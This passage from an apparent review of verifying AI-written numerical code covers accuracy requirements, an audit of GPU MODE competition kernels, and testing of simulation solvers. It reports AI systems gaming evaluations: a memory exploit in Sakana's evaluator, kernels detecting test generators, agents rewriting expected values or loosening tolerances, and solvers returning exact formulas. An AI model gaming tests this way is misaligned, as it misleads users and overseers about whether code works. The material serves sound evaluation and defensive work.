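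Both counts come from keyword searches. The search for papers looked in titles and abstracts for "autoformalization" (translation by AI into a proof assistant's language), or for a word such as "formalize" alongside a reference to a proof assistant. A project counts if its name, description or introductory file mentions Lean 4 or Mathlib, so it could be a finished proof, a student's exercise or an abandoned attempt. Neither count separates work by AI from work by people, although Fountoulakis and colleagues note that coding agents generated part of the 2026 rise on GitHub.

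To know whether a growing share of AI output has guarantees, one would have to compare the number of guaranteed results with everything AI systems produce, including code that nobody proves anything about. If ordinary AI-written code grew a hundredfold while Lean projects grew fiftyfold, the share with proofs would fall by half. The counts show that interest in machine-checked proof has grown very quickly, but they do not measure how capable AI is or how much of its output is reliable.

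Little of the growth concerns numerical computing. Of 12,523 GitHub projects that mention Lean 4 or Mathlib, only 140 mention Lean 4 together with floating point, rounding error, numerical analysis or numerical linear algebra. Including projects that mention Mathlib with one of these terms raises the number to 479, or just under 4%. Mathlib has about 182,000 theorems and lemmas, but a keyword search found only 13 about finite precision, conditioning, stability or convergence in numerical methods. An engineer who wants a machine-checked error bound for an AI-written solver will find very little there to build on.

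## Setting an accuracy requirement and testing numerical code against it

Few AI-written numerical programs come with a proved error bound, so users mostly rely on tests. To test a program, someone first has to state what it must achieve. Even with a clear requirement, a program can pass every test and then fail on a new input of the same kind. In the summer of 2026, this happened to the five top-ranked programs in a public competition, including one built with AI coding agents.

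### Writing the requirement

GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write code for graphics processors (GPUs), held a competition to write a fast numerical kernel for QR factorization. A kernel is a short, heavily used routine that performs one operation. The competition's rules show what a written accuracy requirement needs to contain.

A QR factorization writes a matrix A as a product QR. R is upper triangular, meaning that every entry below its diagonal is zero. Q is orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. It follows that QᵀQ is the identity matrix I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 3) is the product of Q, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and R, with rows (5, 3) and (0, 1). To solve Ax = b, a program can compute Qᵀb and then solve Rx = Qᵀb from the bottom row up, one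 unknown at a time. Programs that fit curves to data often use the same factorization.

After naming the operation, a requirement should list the permitted inputs: their sizes, the range of their entries and any special structure. It should also mention rank-deficient matrices, in which some columns are combinations of others. Otherwise, the supplier may assume these matrices will never occur while the user assumes the program can handle them. They can arise when two sensors record the same quantity. A rank-deficient matrix has a QR factorization, but some fast methods divide by a number that is zero for such matrices. The competition's checker applied the same limits to rank-deficient and ill-conditioned matrices as to all others.

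The requirement should also name the number formats. The participant sankalp, who came 12th of 183, writes in *Auto-research with codex* that entrants received and returned single-precision numbers but could use 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit formats for the steps in between. Demanding the same digits as an existing library makes little sense because, as Demmel and colleagues point out, two correct libraries can add the same numbers in different orders and round differently.

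A tolerance is therefore the better test. The competition's checker set two:

‖R − QᵀA‖₁ ≤ 20 n ε ‖A‖₁

‖QᵀQ − I‖₁ ≤ 100 n ε

Here n is the order of the matrix (its number of rows), ε is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and ‖·‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values. The factorization residual, R − QᵀA, measures how well the factors reproduce A. The orthogonality residual, QᵀQ − I, measures how far Q is from orthogonal. A checker needs both, because a program that returned all zeros for Q and R would make the factorization residual exactly zero.

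Meeting these tolerances does not guarantee an accurate solution to Ax = b. For n = 512, the factorization tolerance is 0.12% of ‖A‖₁. If the condition number is 1,000, a backward error of that size could cause a forward error of more than 100%. Users who know what accuracy they need can calculate the tolerance from it instead. For an answer within 1% and a condition number of at most 1,000, the backward error should be no more than about 0.001%.

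Finally, the requirement has to cover exceptional values. A result too large for the format becomes an infinity, and an operation with no sensible answer, such as infinity minus infinity, gives NaN ("not a number"). The competition's checker rejected any output that contained either. For inputs that already contain infinities or NaNs, Demmel and colleagues favor the rule that these values should reach the output unless there is a clear mathematical reason for them not to. For instance, a routine that multiplies a matrix product by zero need not read the matrices, so infinities and NaNs in them need not reach the output.

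The rule does not specify which exceptional value should appear, because the value can depend on the order of the operations. For example, a computer might add x, x, 3, −x and −x, where x is more than half the largest number the format can hold. Depending on the order, it may return plus infinity, minus infinity, NaN, 0 or the correct answer, 3. Demmel and colleagues plan to grade exception handling as pass or fail but have not yet written the tests.

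A complete requirement for a QR kernel might then read: "For every single-precision matrix of order 1 to 4,096 whose nonzero entries are between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ in absolute value, including rank-deficient matrices, return finite single-precision factors that meet both tolerances. The program may use any arithmetic internally. The output must contain an infinity or a NaN if the input does."

### Three grades for matrix multiplication

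Demmel and colleagues offer three ready-made accuracy requirements for matrix multiplication. Grade A is the error bound given earlier for this operation. Grades B and C have the same form, f(n) · ε times a measure of how large the numbers are, but use looser measures.

| Grade | Measure of size for the entry in row i, column j |
|---|---|
| A | The sum of the sizes of the terms that add up to this entry |
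| B | The largest entry in row i of A times the largest entry in column j of B |
| C | The largest entry anywhere in A times the largest entry anywhere in B |

The three grades differ little if all the entries are of similar size, but they can differ enormously otherwise. Suppose row i of A is (1, 10⁻²⁰), column j of B is (10⁻²⁰, 1), and each matrix has an entry of 10¹⁰ somewhere else. The correct value of entry (i, j) of AB is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. In double precision, leaving out f(n), grade A allows an error of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, so nearly every digit must be right. Grade B allows about 10⁻¹⁶, so the program may return 0. Grade C allows about 10,000.

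Webb Miller proved in 1975 that any method that satisfies the grade A bound needs on the order of n³ operations, so Strassen's method and its relatives, which use fewer, cannot satisfy it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They fail because of the cancellation described earlier, where (1 + c) − c gives 0 instead of 1 when c is 10¹⁶. A fixed amount of extra precision only raises the size of c at which this happens. With 20 significant digits, the result is correct when c is 10¹⁶ but is 0 again when c is 10²⁵.

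A Strassen-like method can reach grade B with little extra computation. The program rescales the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second to length 1, multiplies the matrices, and then undoes the scaling.

The grade also affects larger calculations built on matrix multiplication. Demmel and colleagues prove this for one version of Cholesky factorization, which writes a suitable symmetric matrix as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. If the routines it uses are graded A or B, the factorization keeps a strong error bound that does not get worse when the units of the unknowns change, for example from meters to nanometers. If they are graded C, only a weaker bound is guaranteed, and it can become useless when the units differ widely. Demmel and colleagues expect the same for QR and for elimination but have not proved it.

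Demmel and colleagues tested five widely used libraries for double-precision matrix multiplication, including NVIDIA's cuBLAS, on square matrices of order 32 to 1,024. All five earned an A at every matrix size and range of entries tested. Research programs that imitate double precision with 8-bit integers, which AI chips process very quickly, earned a B. cuBLAS can use the same method but switches to ordinary arithmetic if the entries vary too much in size. When Demmel and colleagues gave it false information about that range, its errors became as large as those of the research programs. Its A therefore depends on a range check that their tests do not examine separately.

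### Making tests expensive to game

Users who cannot see a vendor's code have to infer its grade from tests. Demmel and colleagues call it "gaming" when a method earns a higher grade than it deserves by doing well on the difficult cases in the tests but not on all difficult cases. An AI system that keeps the fastest version that passes the tests can produce such a method without anyone intending it.

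They refined their tests by considering how a program could evade each one. The easiest way to detect a Strassen-like method is to set some rows of A and columns of B to zero. Ordinary multiplication then gives exact zeros in the matching rows and columns of the product, while Strassen's method leaves small rounding errors. But a program that rescales its rows and columns can detect the zero ones and fill in the zeros itself.

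The next test makes the zeros harder to detect by picking a row of A and a column of B whose nonzero entries never line up, so every term in their product is zero although neither is zero as a whole. A program can game this test too by replacing every suspiciously small result with zero, a trick an audience member suggested at a talk. In response, Demmel and colleagues changed the test so that some of the correct answers are about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of zero, and surrounded them with very large entries. The counts below are the number of wrong values among those each test examines, for matrices of order 32.

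| Method | Zero rows and columns | Hidden zeros | Hidden tiny values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplication | 0 of 768 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Strassen | 524 of 768 | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Strassen with rescaling | 0 of 768 | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Strassen with rescaling and small results set to zero | 0 of 768 | 0 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

A developer could still write code that recognizes even the last test and switches to a slow, accurate method. To make that computationally demanding, Demmel and colleagues propose hiding several tests in random rows and columns of one large multiplication of random dimensions. The test code is public, but users can choose their own secret random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the test matrices.

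They have no proof that this is enough. They argue that any quick way of detecting the test cases would also flag most other difficult inputs, and many easy ones, so the program would lose its speed advantage. This seems plausible for a supplier whose aim is speed. They acknowledge that the tests offer no protection against a program designed to return a wrong answer once in a million runs. Passing also means only that these tests found no violation, although a failure proves that the program does not deserve the grade.

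### When the evaluator itself has a flaw

The program that runs the tests can also be faulty. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Like AlphaEvolve, it generates many candidates, tests them and builds on the best. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, but some reported speedups were far larger, including one of 381 times.

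The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and accepted the kernel if the difference was within a tolerance. An outside user then examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed this comparison (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). Within days, Sakana issued a correction acknowledging that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). An exploit of this type could arise if an evaluator computes the correct answer first and leaves it in memory. A kernel that returns the contents of that memory would match perfectly and take almost no time.

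Even with the memory flaw repaired, the 250 tasks, a collection known as KernelBench, had loopholes. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Some tasks have outputs so small that a large relative error still falls within the tolerance. In others, the output hardly varies with the random seed, so a kernel can skip much of the computation. KernelBench also tests each task with only one input configuration. Kernels that used these loopholes achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. When the researchers excluded the flawed tasks, their system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

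Their replacement, robust-kbench, runs each kernel with several input configurations and starting states. The best kernels they found with it ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, a useful gain but far less than 381 times. They also had language models screen kernels for errors before running them. On a set of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the screeners for numerical errors were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to save computing time by discarding weak candidates, which is how the researchers used it, but not to accept a kernel.

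Others now treat Sakana's original collection of about 30,000 kernels with caution. For a comparison on 59 tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the kernels listed as correct for each task, starting with the fastest and moving to the next fastest if a kernel involved gaming or merely called PyTorch.

### The audit of the GPU MODE competition

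No one has reported such a memory flaw in the evaluator for the GPU MODE competition, and its accuracy requirement was explicit. Its weakness was that it used a small, fixed set of tests. Each test case was a batch of matrices with a given size and structure. In the second of two QR competitions, each entry had to pass 22 test cases. The organizers' system then timed it on 12 more, the scored cases, and checked those answers too. Entries that passed all the cases were ranked by speed.

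The winning kernel took 1.22 milliseconds, making it 107 times faster than the 131-millisecond baseline, which calls NVIDIA's QR routine through PyTorch. Some participants quote larger factors because they compare with a slower baseline time. For example, sankalp reports a 232-fold speedup, from 419 milliseconds to 1.805. But Fountoulakis and colleagues found 48 recorded runs of the baseline, with a median of 131 milliseconds, and only two were close to 419. Against the median, sankalp's kernel is about 73 times faster.

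The organizers had invited entries from "you and your agents". Over 14 days, sankalp made more than 1,500 submissions with a coding agent, which received timings for each matrix size and kept trying to improve them, sometimes overnight without supervision. Along with other questions, sankalp repeatedly asked the agent for "numerical tricks to exploit the precision slack". The rules allowed this, since entrants could give up any accuracy beyond what was needed to meet the tolerances. The entrant with the fifth-ranked kernel ran nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in 15 days. Both participants said QR factorization was new to them.

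Fountoulakis and colleagues then tested the top five kernels on new inputs. They kept the competition's tolerances, checker, GPU model and test-matrix generator, as well as the seven matrix sizes used in the scored cases. For each size, they used every combination of ten matrix families, five conditioning settings and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 test cases. Only 945 inputs were distinct, because the generator ignores or adjusts the conditioning setting for two families.

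| Kernel | Scored cases failed | New cases failed, of 1,050 | Share | Families with failures, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 of 12 | 155 | 14.8% | 9 |
| 2nd place | 0 of 12 | 46 | 4.4% | 2 |
| 3rd place | 0 of 12 | 327 | 31.1% | 9 |
| 4th place | 0 of 12 | 3 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 5th place | 0 of 12 | 357 | 34.0% | 10 |
| Baseline | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Baseline with coarsely rounded input | 8 of 12 | 619 | 59.0% | 10 |

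The baseline, an existing program, met the requirement on every one of these inputs, so the requirement was achievable. Not all of the winner's failures were marginal, since it returned infinities or NaNs for every rank-deficient input of order 32, 176 or 352. Finite factors that miss the tolerance are more dangerous than these because a user is less likely to notice the error.

Four of the five kernels check whether the input looks like one of the generator's special constructions and, if so, take a shortcut. For matrices of order 1,024, one kernel inspects only four matrices in a batch. If those four fit the generator's recipe for nearly rank-deficient matrices, the kernel factors only 768 of the 1,024 columns. This is gaming as Demmel and colleagues define it, whether a person or an agent thought of it. A user's batch could fit the recipe in the four inspected matrices and differ in the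 others, and the kernel would still take the shortcut.

The fourth-place kernel shows a safer design. It uses its own fast methods for some inputs and falls back on a standard QR routine for others. Fountoulakis and colleagues could identify the fallback because its output matched NVIDIA's bit for bit. All three failures came from the kernel's own methods, so its low overall failure rate understates how often those methods fail. Tests of a program like this should cover every path through the code.

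The tests also covered only the sizes in the scored cases. Demmel and colleagues, describing what is probably the same competition, report that some of the leading kernels crashed when several collaborators tried them on other sizes.

### A tolerance that was too loose for large matrices

The last row of the table shows a deliberately inaccurate program. It rounds each input to bfloat16, which keeps 8 of single precision's 24 significant bits, and then calls the baseline routine. A checker that requires single-precision accuracy should reject its answers.

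The checker rejected all 300 results for matrices of order 32 and 176, but only 49 of 450 for the three largest orders (1,024, 2,048 and 4,096). The tolerance grows in proportion to the matrix order n, which is standard practice because worst-case rounding errors can grow with the number of operations. At order 4,096 the factorization tolerance is almost 1% of ‖A‖₁, or 2.5 times bfloat16's unit roundoff, so discarding two-thirds of the digits seldom causes an error larger than the tolerance.

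So the failures in the table probably understate how much accuracy the kernels lost on large matrices. The tolerances may still suit some purposes, since a factorization good to two digits may be enough for training a neural network, but someone solving engineering equations would need a tighter limit. Before relying on a test, users can easily check whether it measures the accuracy they need by seeing whether it rejects a deliberately degraded program.

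### The other competitions and the limits of the audit

Fountoulakis and colleagues also examined the top five entries in each of three related competitions, which covered an earlier round of QR, Cholesky factorization, and the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of symmetric matrices. All 20 entries across the four competitions had passed the cases their competition scored, but 18 failed on further inputs. All five entries in the earlier QR round failed, with 3 to 245 failures each under that round's looser checker.

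They ran each Cholesky factorization entry on 567 valid inputs and each eigenvalue entry on 996. They counted a failure only if NVIDIA's routine passed on the same input. This precaution mattered because NVIDIA's eigenvalue routine failed the checker on 38 inputs and did not converge on two more. All five Cholesky entries and three of the five eigenvalue entries had failures. The eigenvalue checker was too lenient for large matrices, where it accepted answers computed from inputs rounded to 8 bits.

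The evidence from these two competitions is stronger in one respect, because Fountoulakis and colleagues repeated some of the failures. For each entry, they chose five failing inputs and ran each input three more times, twice in a fresh software environment. The failures recurred for four of the five Cholesky entries and all three eigenvalue entries. The fifth Cholesky entry had failed on 85 inputs but passed all 15 reruns, and nobody has explained why.

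They did not repeat the QR failures in this way, and they used slightly newer versions of PyTorch and other software than the competition did. A general fault in their setup is unlikely, because the baseline passed all 1,050 cases there and the five kernels passed the scored ones. But some failures could be intermittent or specific to those software versions.

The audit shows that passing the competition's tests was poor evidence of meeting the competition's requirement. It does not show that AI writes worse numerical code than people do, because it had no comparison group of kernels written by people under the same pressure for speed, and only some participants have said how they wrote theirs.

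### What twelve passes can prove

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws 12 inputs independently at random. The chance that the program passes all 12 is (1 − p)¹², which equals 5% when p is about 22%. So after 12 passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22%. Including the 22 preliminary cases would give 34 passes and lower that limit to about 8%.

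The third-place kernel failed 31% of the audit's cases. A program with that failure rate would pass 12 independent random tests about 1% of the time, and a program with the winner's failure rate of 15% would pass them about 15% of the time. If the scored cases had been drawn at random from the same mixture as the audit's, the chance of all five kernels passing all 12 would be about six in a million.

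The five kernels could pass with less luck than that, because the scored cases were far from an independent random sample. The organizers chose them in advance, and seven of the 12 were ordinary dense matrices, a family that made up only a tenth of the audit. Each scored case covered up to 50 inputs, but these shared a size and structure, so they added little variety. Most importantly, entrants could submit repeatedly and keep whatever passed, a process that fits programs to the tests.

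Even fresh random tests lose their value if someone can retry without limit. If 1,500 versions of a program each fail on 31% of inputs, and each is tested on 12 new random inputs, about 17 of them will pass all 12 by chance. The calculation above is valid only if the author finished the program before anyone drew the test inputs. The tester should therefore freeze the program, then generate the inputs from a secret seed, and start again with new inputs after any change to the program.

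It takes many tests to show that a program rarely fails. It takes 299 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than 1% of inputs, and about 3 million to show that it fails on fewer than one in a million. In general, n passes without a failure support an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate at that confidence level.

Any such figure applies only to the mixture of inputs that the tester drew from. The second-place kernel failed on 4.4% of the audit's cases, all in two of the ten families, so someone whose matrices never resemble those two might see no failures. The winning kernel would fail every time for someone factoring rank-deficient matrices of order 32. Matrices with random entries are almost never rank deficient, so testing even millions of them would probably not reveal this. Testers therefore need to add difficult cases on purpose, as Demmel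 and colleagues do, and report the results for each kind of input separately.

A proved error bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, so it avoids the sampling problem. For this reason, Fountoulakis and colleagues are building VSCL, a library of machine-checked bounds, and propose a system, VERNA, to test kernels against those bounds.

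## Checking scientific simulations written by AI

Simulations are harder to test than QR kernels. Anyone can check a QR factorization by multiplying the factors, but an engineer simulating a new engine bracket has no exact stress values to compare the results with. Engineers therefore begin with code verification, in which they run the code on problems with known answers.

### Known and manufactured solutions

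The traditional test is to run the program on a problem with a known exact solution. Roy points out in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that complex equations have few exact solutions, and that these often involve major simplifications. One example is the flow between two parallel plates, one of which is sliding. The fluid's speed increases linearly from the stationary plate to the sliding one, so its second derivative is zero. Viscosity multiplies that derivative in the equation, so a program with the wrong viscosity would still compute this flow correctly.

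The method of manufactured solutions gets around the shortage by starting with an answer and finding a problem that it solves. For example, a rod of length 1 has its ends held at temperature zero. In suitable units, its steady temperature u satisfies −u″ = f, where f is the heat supplied at each point. The tester picks an answer that is zero at both ends, say u = sin(πx). Differentiating twice gives f = π² sin(πx). The tester gives the program this f and compares its output with sin(πx).

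The heating does not have to be physically realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics. Roy recommends smooth functions whose derivatives do not vanish, chosen so that no term in the equation dominates the others. Otherwise a mistake in a small term could go unnoticed. The program must also accept any f, so it may need to be modified. The method cannot find mistakes that only make a program slow or prone to crashing. Its use for shock waves was still an open research question when Roy wrote in 2004.

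The method is still in use. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) applies it to new viscosity code for fusion research. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, describes an AI agent that derives manufactured solutions and uses them to test its own solvers. This saves tedious algebra, but if the agent has misunderstood the equation, it may derive f from the same misunderstanding, and its faulty solver will then pass the tests.

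### The refinement test

A comparison on one mesh shows how large the error is, but not how large it should be. Roy therefore recommends the stricter test of measuring how fast the error shrinks as the mesh gets finer. A method has order p if its error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where h is the mesh spacing. The standard finite-difference method for the rod is second order, so halving h should divide the error by four.

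With the rod divided into 9, 18 and 36 intervals, this method's largest errors are 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0006. The observed order is

p = log(coarse error / fine error) / log(coarse spacing / fine spacing)

The errors on the first two meshes give an order of accuracy of log 4 / log 2 = 2. The last two give about 2.1, slightly above 2 because the last error is rounded to 0.0006. The program therefore converges at the rate expected of a second-order method.

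Suppose another program for the same method has errors of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0025. Its observed order is 1, so it contains a fault. A typical cause is a less accurate formula at one boundary. An ordinary test might well miss the fault, since the program does approach the right answer and its last error would pass a tolerance of 0.005. But to bring the error below 0.00001, the correct program needs three more halvings of the mesh and the faulty one needs eight. In three dimensions, every halving multiplies the number of mesh cells by eight, so the faulty program would need more than 30,000 times as many cells as the correct one.

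A wrong coefficient produces a different pattern. If the program uses a heat conductivity that is 0.3% too low, the errors become about 0.013, 0.0055 and 0.0036. As the mesh is refined further, they level off at 0.003 and the observed order falls toward zero.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. But the test problem must run the faulty code, so a program with five kinds of boundary condition needs tests that cover all five.

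The test can also raise false alarms. According to Roy, a correct program may show too low an order if the mesh is too coarse, the solution is not smooth enough, rounding interferes, or an iterative solver stops too early. He advises keeping the rounding and iterative errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error. Cox (2018), in *Solid Mechanics Code Verification*, adds that the reference solution may be inexact. If it is off by 0.001, the measured errors stop shrinking near 0.001 even when the program is right.

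Some developers of AI systems apply these tests to their training material. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used manufactured solutions and mesh refinement to audit a bank of solvers meant for training language models. One solver, for flow through porous material, had an observed order of accuracy of 2.00.

Refinement also helps in real cases, where the exact answer is unknown. Suppose three meshes, each twice as fine as the last, give peak temperatures of 101.00, 100.25 and 100.06 degrees. The changes are 0.75 and 0.19, a ratio of about four, as expected from a second-order method. If the pattern continues, further refinement will lower the result by a third of 0.19, or about 0.06, to a limit of about 100.00. That 0.06 is an estimate of the finest mesh's discretization error, not a proved bound. Refinement also can't show whether the program solves the right equation,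 because a program that solves the wrong one can converge in the same way.

### Conserved quantities and independent programs

Physical laws provide checks that work for any input. The heat leaving a rod in a steady state must equal the heat supplied to it, and the forces at a beam's supports must balance its load. *FEM-Bench* (2025) lists such equilibrium checks among the standard ones in mechanics, along with symmetry, energy consistency and patch tests. A patch test checks whether a small group of mesh elements reproduces a simple deformation exactly.

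These checks are quick, but many wrong answers pass them. If someone enters twice the correct stiffness for a beam, the support forces still balance the load, even though the beam bends only half as much as it should.

Another option is to compare the results with those of an independent program. Roy warns that agreement with an unverified program proves little, and that new programs often borrow algorithms from older ones. Two programs written by the same language model raise the same concern, because the model may have misread the problem in the same way both times.

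### How often AI-written finite element code is right

The finite element method divides a body into small pieces and approximates the solution on each with simple functions. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 finite element tasks, such as bending a thin plate or computing the vibrations of a solid. Each model tried every task five times, writing a Python function from a detailed specification without being able to run it. An attempt succeeded if the function matched a reference program on a fixed set of inputs. Passing this test does not guarantee correct results on other inputs, as the audit of the GPU kernels showed.

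The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of attempts, and the weakest in 32.9%. Success rates varied even more between tasks. Fourteen of the 15 models solved one mesh-generation task every time, but only four of 75 attempts produced correct shape functions for a certain triangular plate element.

Six of the models also worked as agents, with a harness, the software around the model, that let them run their code, look at the results and revise. Hamdi and colleagues report Pass@3, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³, the estimated chance that all three do. In their example, a model solves a task in three of five attempts, a success rate of 60%. There are ten ways to pick three of the five attempts. Every pick includes a success, because only two attempts failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one pick consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is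 10%.

Claude Opus 5, using a simple harness, had a plain success rate of 85.9%, which is the relevant figure for a single run. Its Pass@3 was 96.5%, which is relevant to someone who can tell which of three programs is correct. Its Pass³ was 77.1%, which is relevant to someone who plans to use the agent repeatedly without such a check.

### Why agents submit wrong code

In 249 runs, the agent submitted a program that was wrong, even though it had tested the code in some way. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks into six categories, and a run could fall into several.

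| Weakness | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as matrix symmetry, and its solver also failed on a distorted mesh |
| Tests share an error or unchecked assumption with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
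| Agent adjusts the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with its own wrong value |
| Agent changes the code after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision that produced an impossible negative strain |
| Ineffective pass criteria | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

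Agents often showed the two most common weaknesses together, trying a few easy cases and confirming only general properties, much like checking that a beam's support forces balance. Testing with a manufactured solution on a distorted mesh would probably have caught the first two errors in the table.

Language models assigned the categories. Three of them agreed completely on only 104 runs, and a fourth decided the other 145. The analysis also left out the successful runs. If agents in those runs tested their code just as poorly, the percentages would describe how agents test in general, not why some fail.

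### Separate agents for coding and testing

Writing good tests turned out to be a different skill from writing good code. When Hamdi and colleagues asked the models for tests alone, only 49.9% of Claude Fable 5.1's tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones prepared for the study. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate, at 82.6%.

They then gave the two jobs to separate agents. The tester writes tests from the specification without seeing the coder's source code and describes any failures to the coder. Only the tester can decide when to submit. With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%. The better arrangement gave each model the job it had scored lower on when working alone, but the difference is only four runs out of 85 and could be chance.

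In one run, Fable wrote a solver for a rubber-like material that matched an exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra, the tester, then tried other loads and meshes. When it shifted every point on the boundary by the same amount, a point inside moved by a different amount, which led Fable to find an incorrect derivative in its code. The uniform deformation, like the flow between two plates, had been too simple to reveal the mistake.

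Hamdi and colleagues call this experiment exploratory, and it cannot show how much the separate tester contributed because they never ran Fable or Astra alone in the harness. They compared the results only with code that each model wrote in one response, where Pass³ was 79.4% for Fable and 68.8% for Astra, so some of the gain may come from being able to run the code. They also designed the arrangement after studying failures on the same 17 tasks. In 16 of 170 runs (9%), the tester approved a wrong program.

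### Solvers that skip the equation

Other benchmarks cover a wider range of partial differential equations, which describe heat, waves, fluids and stress. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) has 645 problems, and a solver passes only if it runs, is accurate and is fast enough. Using the finite element library DOLFINx, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 54.1% of the problems on the first attempt. GPT-5.4 improved from 46.0% to 59.8% when it had three attempts and could see what had gone wrong.

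These figures date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. They also understate accuracy, because solvers that are accurate enough but too slow count as failures. With another library, deal.II, 35.1% of Gemini's solvers failed this way.

Most of the reference answers in *PDEAgent-Bench* come from manufactured solutions, and problems built this way can reveal their answers to the AI system being tested. In the rod example, anyone who knows calculus and sees f = π² sin(πx) can guess that u = sin(πx). A program that just prints this formula gets a perfect score without solving the equation.

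Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, measured how often an agent's program returns the exact solution instead of computing a numerical one. An agent using GPT-5.2 attempted 290 tasks five times each, and 1,162 of the 1,450 runs passed. In 125 of those passes, about one in ten, the program returned the exact solution. Five of these programs ran a solver and then discarded the result. The 125 programs were easy to spot because their errors were below 10⁻¹⁴, far smaller than the discretization error of a real solver.

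The instructions had not ruled out this shortcut. When Linghu and Wang prohibited it, every passing program solved its equation numerically, and 107 of the 125 runs that had used the shortcut still passed. So the agent could solve most of these problems numerically, although its original score did not prove it.

Reading a program is not always enough to tell whether it takes the shortcut. Two experts examined 90 complicated programs and agreed that 42 were not genuine solvers. Linghu and Wang then ran all 90 on changed problems and found that none had returned the known answer, though 28 worked only on problems structured like the original.

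A better defense is to use problems with no exact formula and keep the numerical reference answers hidden. On 32 such tasks, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 128 runs. The accuracy requirement was loose, allowing errors of 3% to 10%, but most of the programs were far more accurate.

In a further experiment on these tasks, the agents wrote 64 new programs, and Linghu and Wang reran each on altered versions of its task. All 34 programs that had passed the original task also passed every altered version. Of the 30 that had not passed, 16 failed because their method was too crude for the coarse mesh, and 12 because the description of their group of tasks left out a definition.

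Reference answers can be wrong too. Linghu and Wang found a sign error in ten of their original tasks. In a later experiment on a task with the same error, two programs solved the equation as written and failed because their answers were the exact negative of the reference answer.

### The right solver for the wrong problem

None of these tests checks whether the equation is the right one. With MOOSE, a widely used simulation framework, the user lists the terms of the equation in an input file, and MOOSE supplies the solver. The solver can work perfectly even if the file describes the wrong problem.

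Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, asked three models to write input files for the simulation software MOOSE from 220 requests. Depending on the model, 41% to 60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the figure was 68%. In 56 of 63 wrong files sampled, the mistakes changed the solution by more than 1%. The models wrote each file in a single call, and at least GPT-5.4 had its reasoning mode turned off, so a model that can reason for longer and revise its files may do better.

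A refinement test would not catch these errors, because MOOSE would converge to the correct solution of the wrong problem. Song and colleagues instead wrote a program that reads the file, reconstructs the equation and compares it with the intended one, without running a simulation or using a language model. When they deliberately introduced 1,313 errors, the program flagged 1,286 and did not approve any of the other 27 files. It also accepted all 962 files that they had rewritten without changing the physics.

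The comparison's reliability depends on how well the intended problem is stated. When a model wrote that statement based on its own interpretation of the request, the program's feedback sometimes led it to change correct code to match a misinterpretation. When an expert wrote the statement, the feedback helped all four models tested more than checking their own work did.

### The Judge Agent

In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) automates many of the checks described above. One AI agent turns a request into a written specification. Before anything runs, a second agent, the Judge, checks that the units are consistent, the problem has a unique, stable solution, and the time step is short enough. A third agent writes and runs the solver. The Judge then checks the result against conservation laws and physical limits.

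Yang counts silent failures, which are wrong answers given without warning. Without the Judge, 42% of 134 test cases failed silently. The checks before the run reduced this to 6%, and the checks afterward reduced it to 1.5%, or two cases. Both involved points where the equations allow more than one solution, as when a compressed column can buckle to either side.

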